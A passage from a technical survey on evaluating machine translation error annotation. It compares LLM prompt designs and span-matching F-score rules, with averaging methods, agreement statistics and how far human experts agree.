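The most systematic comparison of prompts is in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), which used 600 English-to-Russian translations that professional linguists had annotated under RATE, a protocol with five severity levels. The table shows how GPT-5.2 performed with different instructions. The GEMBA-MQM prompt kept its three worked examples, and the other prompts had no complete examples.

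| Instructions | Precision | Recall | Span F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 42.1 | 19.9 | 27.0 |
| MQM guidelines for human annotators, adapted | 53.8 | 22.2 | 31.4 |
| ESA guidelines for human annotators, adapted | 54.5 | 26.3 | 35.5 |
| RATE, short version | 48.3 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| RATE, full definitions | 44.7 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| RATE, full definitions with sample errors | 53.8 | 30.9 | 39.3 |

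Changing the instructions raised the same model's score by 12 points, but even with the best prompt it found fewer than a third of the errors. Full definitions worked less well than the short version until Popov and colleagues added sample errors to illustrate them.

The RATE prompts had an advantage here, since the linguists had also followed RATE. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the short RATE prompt also beat the adapted MQM guidelines on two sets of MQM annotations. But on three sets of ESA annotations, the adapted ESA guidelines did slightly better than the short RATE prompt. A model seems to do better when its instructions resemble those of the people it is compared with.

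Complete worked examples helped only if they were good. Examples from WMT's ordinary ESA annotations lowered the average F-score from 39.3 to 37.0. Popov and colleagues then had several linguists annotate a separate set of translations together and settle their disagreements. Two examples from this set, chosen to cover most categories and severities, raised the score to 44.8. With these examples, the short instructions did slightly better than the long ones, at 45.7, so good examples can partly replace definitions. Going from one example to eight changed the average little but made the results more stable. Differences in the quality of the examples might explain why Almaghout and colleagues had found no benefit from them.

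GPT-5.4 reached 48.7 with the short instructions and the two good examples. Popov and colleagues then tried to improve on this with additional calls:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Span F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| Separate passes for meaning and other errors | 37.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| Second pass that adds and edits errors | 46.3 | 52.2 | 49.1 |
| Three runs at varied randomness, merged | 45.9 | 57.0 | 50.8 |
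| Three different models, merged | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 |

Separate passes found more errors but also produced overlapping and conflicting marks. This is evidence against simply dividing the task, though FACET also restricts what each pass can see, which might make a difference.

The best result came from merging the error lists of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a combination that Popov and colleagues place at the level of professional linguists. Claude read all three lists and wrote a new one, because a simple vote would not work when two models mark the same error with different boundaries, categories or severities. When GPT-5.4 did the merging instead, the score fell to 48.0, below that of GPT-5.4 working alone. Adding two more models, which tended to mark too much, also lowered the score, to 50.3.

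A merged list of errors is harder to treat as an explanation of a verdict, because different models found the errors for different reasons and another model call filtered and described them.

Merging costs about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, compared with $85 for single calls to GPT-5.4 and $48,920 for one professional annotator. The gain on the English to Russian data mostly did not appear in other languages. On the two MQM datasets, the merged list and the single call scored within about half a point of each other. On the ESA data, merging helped for Czech to German, but it lowered the F-score from 19.4 to 18.2 for English to Italian and from 18.3 to 16.1 for English to Chinese. ESA annotators mark far fewer errors, so most of the additional errors in the merged list counted as false positives.

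## Measuring agreement between two sets of marked errors

Two people can find the same error but mark different characters, for instance if one highlights only the incorrect word and the other highlights the whole phrase. Before computing a span F-score, researchers have to decide how much two marks must overlap to count as the same error. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compared the common criteria on 13 automatic evaluators. One evaluator ranked last under some criteria and first under others.

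The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $F = 2PR/(P+R)$, or 0 if both are 0. Swapping the roles of the judge's marks and the gold annotation swaps precision and recall but leaves F unchanged. The F-score can therefore also compare two human annotators when neither is the reference, as in *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that may trigger cognitive biases.

### What counts as a match

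Let $\hat S$ be the set of spans the judge marked and $S$ the set of gold spans. The length of a span $s$ in characters is $|s|$, and $|\hat s \cap s|$ is the number of characters that spans $\hat s$ and $s$ share.

Perrella and colleagues first match spans one-to-one. Each of the judge's spans can match at most one gold span, and vice versa, so a single long mark can't count as a match for more than one error. If several matchings are possible, they use the one with the highest F-score. $M$ is the resulting set of matched pairs.

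**Exact match** pairs two spans only if they start and end at the same characters. **Any overlap** pairs them if they share at least one character. In both cases, each pair earns full credit:

$$P = \frac{|M|}{|\hat S|} \qquad R = \frac{|M|}{|S|}$$

**Pooled character overlap** counts the characters that matched pairs share, $C$ in total, and divides by all the marked characters:

$$P = \frac{C}{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S} |\hat s|} \qquad R = \frac{C}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

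**MPP**, short for "match with partial overlap and partial credit", works out the shared fraction for each pair first and then averages over spans:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat S|} \sum_{(\hat s, s) \in M} \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|\hat s|} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\hat s, s) \in M} \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|s|}$$

By convention, precision is 1 if the judge marks nothing, and recall is 1 if there are no gold errors. A judge that marks nothing in an error-free segment therefore gets F = 1. If the segment has gold errors but the judge marks none, or the reverse, F is 0.

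Suppose the gold spans in a segment cover characters 1–10 and 31–34, including both ends. The judge marks 6–15 and 31–34, which matches the second error exactly and overlaps the first by five characters.

| Measure | Credit for the first error | Credit for the second error | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Any overlap | 1 | 1 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| MPP | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
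| Pooled characters | 5 of 10 characters | 4 of 4 characters | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |

Precision and recall are equal here because the judge's spans have the same lengths as the gold spans.

Pooling characters gives a lower score than MPP because the judge only half found the longer error. If it had found the ten-character error exactly and half of the four-character one, the pooled score would be 12/14, or 0.86, and MPP would still be 0.75. Perrella and colleagues consider this dependence on length a flaw in pooling. In MQM and ESA, each span stands for one error and is weighted by severity, so a mistranslated "not" can matter more than a clumsy clause ten times as long.

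Popov and colleagues prefer the any-overlap criterion, which they used for the span F-scores quoted above for their prompts. They mainly want to know whether a judge found the same error as an expert, and MPP deducts points even when the two differ only in how much text they mark around it. In their comparison, switching from any overlap to MPP lowered a human expert's precision by 5.7 points and that of three models by between 14.3 and 19.5 points. The models' marks more often ran past the edges of the gold spans.

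A possible compromise is to set a threshold for overlap. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) match two spans if the shared text makes up at least 80% of the shorter one. The first pair in the worked example shares 50% and would not match. However, a four-character error inside a 40-character mark would match, because the mark covers the whole error, so the rule still favours long marks. On 225 translated test questions, xCOMET scored higher than Mistral Large under the threshold rule (0.28 to 0.23) but slightly lower on character overlap (0.26 to 0.28). GPT-5.2 scored well above both on either measure.

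### The WMT25 rule

For the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues used a version of pooled character overlap that accounts for severity. At each character, a program counts the major and minor marks in the gold annotation and in the judge's. Marks earn full credit if their severities match and half credit if they differ. In the worked example, a judge that gave characters 31–34 the wrong severity would get 2 points for them instead of 4, and its F-score would drop from 9/14 to 7/14.

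*Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) applies the same rule to translated speech and also reports F-scores that ignore severity. It counts errors that xCOMET marks as critical as correct where the gold annotation has a major error.

The WMT25 rule does not match spans one-to-one. "I don't speak Spanish!" has three gold spans, and a tagger that joins the last two into "Spanish!", as xCOMET does, can still mark exactly the right nine characters. Leaving severity aside, that tagger gets a perfect score under the WMT25 rule but 0.78 under MPP, because "Spanish!" can match only one of the two gold spans and the other counts as missed.

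Perrella and colleagues point out that a judge could mark each of the nine characters as a separate error and still get a perfect score under the WMT25 rule, although the translation would then lose points under MQM for nine errors instead of three. That judge would score 0.45 under MPP. They think a perfect score should require the right number of errors as well as the right places, because MQM computes its score from the number of errors, but they don't regard one-to-one matching as right for every purpose.

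WMT had changed its rule several times before. In 2019 and 2020, the organisers compared each span with the span it overlapped most, which is close to MPP but lets several spans match the same one. In 2023 and 2024, they pooled characters and counted each one once, even if several marks covered it. F-scores from different years are therefore not directly comparable.

### Averaging over a test set

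There are two ways to compute agreement over a test set of thousands of segments. Macro-averaging computes an F-score for each segment and takes the mean. Micro-averaging computes one precision and one recall over all the spans in the test set, as if the segments were one long text.

Suppose we add two error-free segments to the worked example. One judge marks nothing. The other marks 6–15 and 31–34 as before and raises one false alarm in each new segment. The table gives their scores under MPP.

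| Judge | Segment with two errors | First error-free segment | Second error-free segment | Macro | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Marks four spans | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For the second judge's micro score, dividing the credit of 1.5 by the judge's four marks gives a precision of 0.375, and dividing it by the two gold errors gives a recall of 0.75. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.50. The first judge has a recall of 0, so its micro score is 0.

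Macro-averaging strongly favours a judge that marks no errors. A false alarm in an error-free segment lowers that segment's score from 1 to 0, while a missed error often lowers a segment's score by much less. Real test sets contain many error-free segments. In the MQM data that Perrella and colleagues used, the share of translations with no marked errors ranged from 19% for Chinese to English in 2023 to 77% for English to Spanish in 2024. On the Spanish data, a judge that never marked anything would have a macro F-score of 0.77.

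Micro-averaging gives no credit for correctly leaving a segment unmarked. Almaghout and colleagues therefore compute a separate F-score for recognising error-free segments, and WMT made recognising them a separate task in 2026.

### Testing the measures with worse judges

Perrella and colleagues tested the measures by making four judges worse on purpose and checking whether their scores fell. They couldn't check which measure reproduces the true ranking of the judges, because nobody knows that ranking. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B, and the data came from WMT's MQM test sets for 2022 to 2024.

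The first test lengthened every span by adding characters on both sides. MPP scores fell, as they should when the location of an error becomes less precise. Exact-match scores dropped almost to zero after even a small extension. Scores that count any overlap as a match rose, because a longer span is more likely to touch a gold span. For example, if the gold error is at 1–10 and a judge marks 12–15, the mark gets no credit. Adding three characters on each side turns it into 9–18, which gets full credit.

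Lengthening spans can also help under character overlap, though for a different reason. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a competition system for finding errors in translations involving Arabic dialects. Character overlap made up half of the competition score. Lengthening the system's spans raised that score by 0.0090, but the MPP score by only 0.0019. The longer spans covered more of the gold text but were less precise.

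In the second test, Perrella and colleagues deleted some of the judges' marks at random. Micro-averaged scores fell, but macro-averaged scores rose, and they rose further as more marks were deleted. The effect was stronger when the researchers deleted the mark from each segment where a judge had found only one error, which produces as many unmarked segments as possible.

These tests are good grounds for rejecting any-overlap matching and macro-averaging as ways to rank judges. The case for MPP over exact match is less direct, since exact match with micro-averaging also passes both tests. Perrella and colleagues argue that exact match is too strict because human annotators often disagree about boundaries. They also argue against pooled characters because MQM and ESA do not weigh errors by length.

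### How the ranking changes

The table shows how five of the 13 evaluators ranked on the two language pairs with MQM annotations in the WMT25 data, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. The WMT25 column does not account for severity.

| Evaluator | Exact match, micro | Any overlap, micro | WMT25 rule, micro | MPP, micro | MPP, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
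| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| AIP, second entry | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| xCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| AutoLQA 4.1 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA 4.1, a GPT model trained on annotated translations, had the lowest recall of the 13 evaluators under MPP, at 5.8%. It therefore ranks last with micro-averaging, but it ranks first with macro-averaging because it left so many segments unmarked.

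AIP's rank depends on how the measure treats the length of marked spans. Its prompt told OpenAI's reasoning models to mark only errors they were sure of, and only the smallest piece of text responsible. Short, exact marks score very well under exact match but badly when characters are pooled, because they cover little of the text that annotators marked. xCOMET-XL shows the opposite pattern, rising from 12th under exact match to third under the WMT25 rule.

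In the official WMT25 results, the winner also depended on the averaging method. GemSpanEval led the main entries on the micro average, 13.5 to AIP's 11.6, but AIP led on the macro average, 30.3 to GemSpanEval's 13.5. Lavie and colleagues trace part of the difference to translations into Egyptian Arabic. Many of these were in the wrong variety of Arabic, so annotators marked whole segments as errors. A few such segments contain more marked characters than many ordinary errors combined. On this language pair, AIP scored 18.9 with macro-averaging and 4.6 with micro-averaging.

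The precision and recall columns in those results have probably been swapped. Lavie and colleagues list AIP with much higher recall than precision, which would be odd for a system built to mark little. On the MQM data, Perrella and colleagues found a precision of 35% and a recall of 10% for the same entry. The swap would not affect the F-scores.

### The WMT26 rule

For its 2026 competition, WMT adopted MPP with micro-averaging and added weights for severity. A major error has a weight of 1 and a minor error a weight of 0.25. With $w$ for the weight of a span, the precision is

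$$P = \frac{\sum_{(\hat s, s) \in M} w(\hat s)\, c(\hat s, s)\, \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|\hat s|}}{\sum_{\hat s \in \hat S} w(\hat s)}$$

The factor $c$ is 1 if the two severities agree and smaller if they don't. Recall has the same form but uses the weights and lengths of the gold spans. The program looks for the best one-to-one matching, or uses a faster approximate method if that takes too long.

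Suppose in the worked example the error at 1–10 is minor, the one at 31–34 is major, and the judge labels both correctly. The half-found error now contributes 0.25 × 0.5 and the other contributes 1, so the F-score is 1.125/1.25 = 0.90. If the severities were swapped, the F-score would be 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. Plain MPP gives 0.75 in both cases.

The weights also apply to false alarms. Adding one in each of the two error-free segments lowers the judge's F-score from 0.90 to 0.75 if the judge calls them minor and to 0.50 if it calls them major. The WMT25 rule lowered the score when the judge gave a real error the wrong severity, but it treated minor and major false alarms the same.

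With these weights, four minor errors count as much as one major error, which is close to MQM's ratio of five to one. The rule measures something slightly different from error detection alone, because a judge can make up for missing many minor errors by finding the major ones.

### Agreement on scores and error counts

Annotators also give scores, and researchers often compare these by correlation. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, which is enough if only the ranking matters. It doesn't measure whether the scores are the same. Suppose one annotator gives three translations 90, 80 and 70, and another gives them 70, 60 and 50. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, although the annotators are 20 points apart on every translation.

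Almaghout and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha instead, for MQM and ESA scores and for the number of major and minor errors in a segment. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' values for the same segment. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two values, from any segment. In the example, $D_o$ is 20², or 400. The six scores are 90, 80, 70, 70, 60 and 50, and the average squared difference over all 15 pairs is also 400. Alpha is therefore 0, which means chance-level agreement, even though the correlation is 1. Alpha is negative when disagreement within segments is greater than chance would produce.

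Alpha can handle more than two annotators. To compare a model with people, Almaghout and colleagues replace each round of human annotation in turn with the model's annotations, compute alpha for each resulting group, and average the results. With three human rounds, each group still contains two of them, so the model's score partly reflects agreement between people. This can make a weak model look better than a direct comparison would.

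By convention, researchers draw tentative conclusions only from data with an alpha of at least 0.667. Almaghout and colleagues use this threshold but doubt that it is realistic for detailed annotation of translations, where even trained people have to make subjective choices.

Alpha on error counts can't show whether annotators found the same errors. Suppose two annotators each mark two minor errors in every segment that contains a mistake, but never the same errors. Their counts and MQM scores agree perfectly, but their span F-score is 0. Counts are still a useful check. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) correlates the number of spans each annotator marks, because a low correlation can reveal that someone is skipping examples or marking far too much.

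### Correcting spans for chance

The span F-scores above don't correct for chance agreement. If most of a text is wrong, even random marks will often overlap a gold span. Cohen's kappa, which is commonly used to correct for chance when comparing labels, requires a fixed list of items that both annotators label. Spans don't form such a list, because each annotator decides how many there are and where they begin and end.

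The gamma coefficient extends the idea behind alpha to spans. It aligns the two sets of marks to minimise total disagreement in position and category, with a penalty for each unmatched mark. It then compares this disagreement with the amount expected by chance. Unlike MPP, gamma can count two marks that are close but don't overlap as partial agreement.

Gamma is undefined if either annotator marked nothing, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* leaves such examples out of the calculation. This is a serious gap when judging translations. In the example with two error-free segments, the judge's false alarms on those segments would not affect gamma. Gamma therefore works best alongside an F-score.

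Thellmann and colleagues rely mainly on matched spans. They check their results with another chance-corrected measure, a version of Krippendorff's alpha for tasks in which annotators choose the span boundaries themselves.

### What the measures miss

Measures of overlap can't score omissions, because an omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark. Almaghout and colleagues compute a separate F-score for missing content. In the WMT26 format, a judge reports omissions in a separate field, which can be empty, minor or major. The field holds one value per translation, so a judge can't record whether one sentence is missing or three. WMT does not specify how the field counts towards the main score.

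Two different boundaries for the same error can also be equally good. In the German lamp review discussed earlier, the error is the "im" before "Büro". One annotator might mark only "im", and another "im Büro", since the preposition is wrong only with that noun. A translator would make the same correction either way. Counting any overlap as a match gives full credit, requiring an exact match gives none, and MPP gives an F-score of 0.44.

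Popov and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having GPT-5.4 decide which marks describe the same error, whatever their boundaries. On this measure, a human expert had an F-score of 53.1 and three models scored between 51.7 and 54.1. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three, so it may have matched marks like its own too readily. Popov and colleagues use the result only as a supplement.

Finally, two annotators can mark the same words for different reasons. For example, FACET flagged "Bürstenfabrik" as an inconsistency, where an expert would see a mistranslation. MPP gives full credit for the match. WMT lets entrants add a category to each span but ignores it in scoring. Almaghout and colleagues also compute F-scores that require the categories to match, which would count this case as a disagreement.

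## How far experts agree with one another

An F-score treats the gold annotation as correct, even though that annotation is often one person's work. If that person missed an error that the judge found, the finding counts as a false positive and lowers the judge's score. How often this happens depends on who the annotators are and how carefully they read.

### Who counts as an expert

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used professional translators who regularly do MQM annotation. For Almaghout and colleagues' 70 language pairs, the vendor looked for people fluent in the source language with a native-level command of the target language, and hired linguists for rare pairs when it couldn't find professional graders. In *Pearmut*, which presents the annotation tool that WMT uses in 2026, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) expect the annotators to be researchers, their colleagues,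 translation companies or crowd-workers.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) complain that papers often call annotators "experts" without giving their qualifications or training. To find out how much this matters, they compared three groups' marks on Russian translations of 497 English paragraphs from WMT 2024. Each paragraph had one human translation and seven machine translations.

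| Annotators | Protocol | Median time per translation | Errors marked | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT campaign annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house staff, native Russian speakers with advanced English | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| 13 professional translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The translators had degrees in linguistics or translation and had passed an editing test and an interview. They used RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation), which has fewer error categories than MQM but five levels of severity. Levels 5 and 4 cover errors that seriously distort the meaning or mislead the reader. Levels 3 and 2 cover awkward or ungrammatical wording that keeps the essential information, and level 1 covers details that some translators wouldn't call mistakes. Translators also score accuracy and fluency separately, from 0 to 100.

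To compare RATE with the other protocols, Popov and colleagues count levels 4 and 5 as major, levels 2 and 3 as minor, and ignore level 1. The number of major errors depends heavily on this cutoff. The translators marked 1.25 errors per translation at level 3, so counting those as major would raise the number of major errors per translation from 1.74 to 2.99.

RATE can't explain most of the gap between the groups, because the in-house staff used ESA and still marked five times as many errors as the WMT annotators. The staff had stronger qualifications, took more time and had some extra examples in their instructions. Popov and colleagues couldn't afford to have the same people use every protocol, so it's unclear how much RATE adds.

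The translators caught 90% of the errors marked in the WMT campaign, while the WMT annotators caught only 21% of the errors the translators marked. The 90% is somewhat inflated because it is an average over translations that counts a translation as fully covered if the WMT annotators marked nothing in it. They made an average of 0.65 marks per translation, so at least 35% of translations had none, and the average for the rest is at most about 85%. Even so, the translators evidently found most of the errors the WMT annotators found, and many more.

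Careful annotators also differ. The translators caught 65% of the errors the in-house group marked, and the in-house group caught 52% of the errors the translators marked. When three in-house annotators marked the same translations, the overlap between pairs of them averaged 59%.

### When the gold annotation is incomplete

Suppose a paragraph has five errors, but the gold annotation contains only one of them. A judge marks four of the five, including that one, and nothing else. Three of its marks count as false alarms, so its precision is 25% and its F-score is 0.40. A judge that marked only the gold error would have an F-score of 1. With a complete gold annotation, the first judge's F-score would be 0.89.

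The RATE translators would score poorly against the WMT annotation for the same reason. With one-to-one matching, only 0.65 of their 4.66 marks per translation could count as correct, even if they matched every WMT mark. Their precision could be at most 14% and their F-score at most 0.24.

This assumes that the additional marks are real errors and not just fussiness, and the counts of major errors support that assumption. The translators and the in-house staff each marked about 1.7 major errors per translation, although they used different protocols, while the WMT annotators marked 0.22. It seems more likely that the WMT annotators missed serious errors than that both other groups marked errors that weren't there.

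### Judging translations side by side

An annotator who sees one translation at a time may mark a mistake in the first and miss the same mistake in the next. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators do MQM annotation with two translations on the screen. The consistency with which the same annotator marked an error in both translations rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German.

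Agreement between annotators improved less. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. These figures measure agreement on which translation is better or whether the two tie, not whether annotators marked the same spans.

Some of the improvement may come from the annotators' added experience or their memory of the texts, since the same people had annotated the same translations one at a time in 2023 before annotating them side by side in 2024. Their consistency also rose, though less, between translations they had not seen together.

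### Revising marks instead of starting from nothing

Riley and colleagues gave annotators translations with errors already marked and asked them to correct the marks and add any that were missing. The original marks came from the annotator's own earlier work, from another person or from a model (GPT-4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, or a trained version of Gemini 1.0 Pro), and the annotators didn't know which. The table gives percentages of the original marks, first for Chinese to English, then for English to German.

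| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
| Another annotator | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| Model | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

Revision made human annotations more alike, even when they had no annotator in common. For English to German, the character-level F-score between two such annotations rose from 0.32 to 0.39 after both were revised. The revisers had started from different people's marks, so they weren't simply copying the same mistakes, and their higher agreement is good evidence that revision improved the annotations.

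Starting from a model's marks also seemed to help. The resulting annotations agreed better with the revised human annotations than annotations made from scratch did, with one tie. However, the comparison uses only documents where someone who helped make the human reference also revised a model's marks, so part of the improvement could come from the models influencing both sets of annotations. Revising took 12% less time than annotating from scratch for Chinese to English, but only 2% less for English to German.

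*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) applies the same idea to ESA. Annotators marked 1.6 spans per segment with a model's suggestions and 0.5 without them. The increase could mean they found more errors or accepted more suggestions. The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions blindly.

Riley and colleagues tested for this by planting false errors. They marked one or two random words as a major error where none of three earlier annotators had marked anything. On average, annotators left 13% of the planted errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. Most annotators left a smaller share than that, but one left 79% unchanged.

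Revised marks are therefore not independent evidence about the model that supplied the first draft. Suppose a model marks 20 spans, 12 of them real errors and 8 false alarms. If the annotator keeps all 12 real errors and 2 of the false alarms, the model's precision against the revised annotation is 14 out of 20, or 70%, instead of 60%. A model's false alarms are probably more believable than random words, so annotators may keep more of them. A fair test of the model needs gold annotation from people who haven't seen its output.

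### Oversight, boundaries and standards

Experts disagree in part because they overlook errors. When annotators in the study by Riley and colleagues revised their own marks, they kept more than 80% of them and added many new ones. Most of the additions were probably errors they had missed the first time, though a person's standards may also shift a little between readings.

Annotators who notice the same problem can also mark different words. The RATE instructions give a Russian translation of the news that Rachel Brosnahan will play Lois Lane "alongside David Corenswet's Clark Kent", which can be read as saying that she will play both characters. The fault is in the sentence's structure, so one annotator might mark the Russian for "together with" and another the whole second half. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) suggests that disagreement over precise spans is one reason for the low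 agreement on MQM data. It reports span-level alphas of 0.46 and 0.50 for the English to German annotations from WMT 2020 and 2021.

In other cases, annotators see the same words and disagree about whether anything is wrong. In another example from the RATE instructions, the phrase "gene-environment interaction" appears twice in the English but only once in the Russian. An annotator who expects a translation to carry over every phrase would mark an omission. RATE tells annotators not to, because the repetition adds no meaning and would be clumsy in Russian.

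A second reading can correct an oversight, and a measure that gives partial credit reduces the penalty for marking different boundaries. Differences in standards remain until someone writes a rule, but agreement can be very high once the rule is clear. In WMT 2025, ESA annotators for English to Egyptian Arabic had instructions to give 0 to any translation in the wrong variety of Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and Almaghout and colleagues found an alpha above 0.90 between the annotators' scores in every type of text. That figure mostly reflects the rule, and the annotators might agree much less about translations that are in Egyptian Arabic.

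### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

When experts disagree, a model can reasonably be judged by whether it agrees with the rest of a group as well as one of the group's members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

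1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
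4. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three translators and a model label 100 segments as good or bad. The test compares the model with each translator in turn, checking whose labels are closer to those of the other two translators. Each time, the model is closer on 12 segments, the translator is closer on 20, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.80 and the translator's is 0.88. The model passes with the expert allowance of 0.2, even though it did worse than every translator, but fails with an allowance of 0.1. For error spans, "closer" could mean a higher span F-score, since the test works with any measure of similarity.

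Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this test gives the majority label, or the average if the annotators give scores. This is a problem if annotators often miss errors. When two translators miss an error and the third finds it, a model that also misses it scores higher than the third translator on that segment.

A model can also do well on the test by always giving the most common answer. In SummEval, the experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B mostly gave that score too and did at least as well as a human annotator in 87% of cases, compared with about 45% for other models. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

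Results are hardest to trust when annotators agree little with one another. The remaining annotators then give no clear target, so a good model may fail because the comparison is too noisy. But in simulations with unreliable annotators and many categories, models passed more easily because ties were so common. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report human agreement alongside the result.

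*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer minimum for human agreement, for a newer version of the test that doesn't need the same people to annotate every item. This version replaces one of three human labels per item with the model's label and measures how far alpha falls. The allowed fall is 10% of the disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). If the human alpha is 0.60, it may fall by 0.04, but if it is only 0.05, it may fall by 0.095, which would take it below zero. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

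Some translation data would not qualify. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found an alpha close to zero or negative between two rounds of human MQM scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which they take as a sign that one round was faulty. This is a good reason to inspect both rounds, but closer agreement with a model doesn't prove that a round is better.

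### Human agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a model can reach, and it is a useful point of comparison. Two human annotators had an any-overlap F-score of 0.51 in the WMT 2023 data that Almaghout and colleagues used. A judge that scores 0.45 on the same data is therefore close to human level, even though 0.45 looks poor on its own.

But a judge can legitimately agree with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other. Suppose two annotators' scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality of the translations, and their errors are independent. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, while a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.7 with each annotator's.

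Human agreement also doesn't show how close a judge is to the truth. If annotators tend to miss the same errors, a judge that misses them too will look better than one that finds them. The supposed ceiling also depends on who the annotators are. Two of the in-house annotators in the RATE study overlapped by 59%, but the WMT annotators covered only 21% of the professional translators' errors.

Almaghout and colleagues found language pairs where a model agreed with people more than the people agreed with one another. They still advise against replacing the annotators for those language pairs, because the human annotations are too unreliable to justify it.

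## How close models come to experts in marking translation errors

On most test data, a model's error marks agree with an expert's somewhat less than a second expert's do. With a good prompt, the best models tested so far agree with an expert about as much as a second expert does. Whether they agree more than the second expert depends on how closely two marks must coincide to count as a match.

### The WMT competition

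WMT's results suggest a much wider gap. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best systems in 2025 had character F-scores of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. Lavie and colleagues conclude that detecting errors accurately and balancing precision and recall are still challenges.

The human figure may be too high to serve as a benchmark. Most of the 2025 gold annotation follows ESA. Many of these translations have more than one annotation, but Perrella and colleagues point out that the annotations may come from the same person, and people tend to agree with themselves. Popov and colleagues scored a second ESA annotation against the gold one for three language pairs. Even when any overlap counted as a match, the F-scores were only 27.2 for Czech to German, 22.6 for English to Italian and 16.7 for English to Chinese.

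Egyptian Arabic may also have widened the gap. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on it because they were instructed to reject translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. The four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, and Krippendorff's alpha between models and annotators was negative.

The systems still do poorly under a different measure, MPP. When Perrella and colleagues used it to rescore the 2025 entries, the best F-scores were 15.2 on the ESA data and 22.4 on the MQM data, the latter from a Qwen3 model they ran themselves. The competition entries averaged 21.6% precision on the MQM data but only 10.2% on the ESA data, while their recall was slightly higher on the ESA data. We would expect this if ESA annotators leave many real errors unmarked, though the two datasets also cover different languages.

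The human annotation for WMT 2026 is now public. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 error spans in the output of 48 systems, and 19% of the segment-system pairs have more than one annotation. Major errors make up 49% of the spans. WMT's 2026 rule gives a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one, so major errors carry about four fifths of the total weight in data like this, and a judge's score will depend mostly on how well it handles them.

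### Three annotators per translation

A cleaner comparison needs several people to annotate the same translations independently. Perrella and colleagues used four MQM datasets in which three people had marked each translation. They treated one set of marks as gold and scored the other two sets and four models against it. The table gives F-scores under MPP with micro-averaging.

| Annotator | English to German, 2022 | English to Chinese, 2022 | English to German, 2023 | Chinese to English, 2023 |
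|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 43.6 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Second human | 41.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
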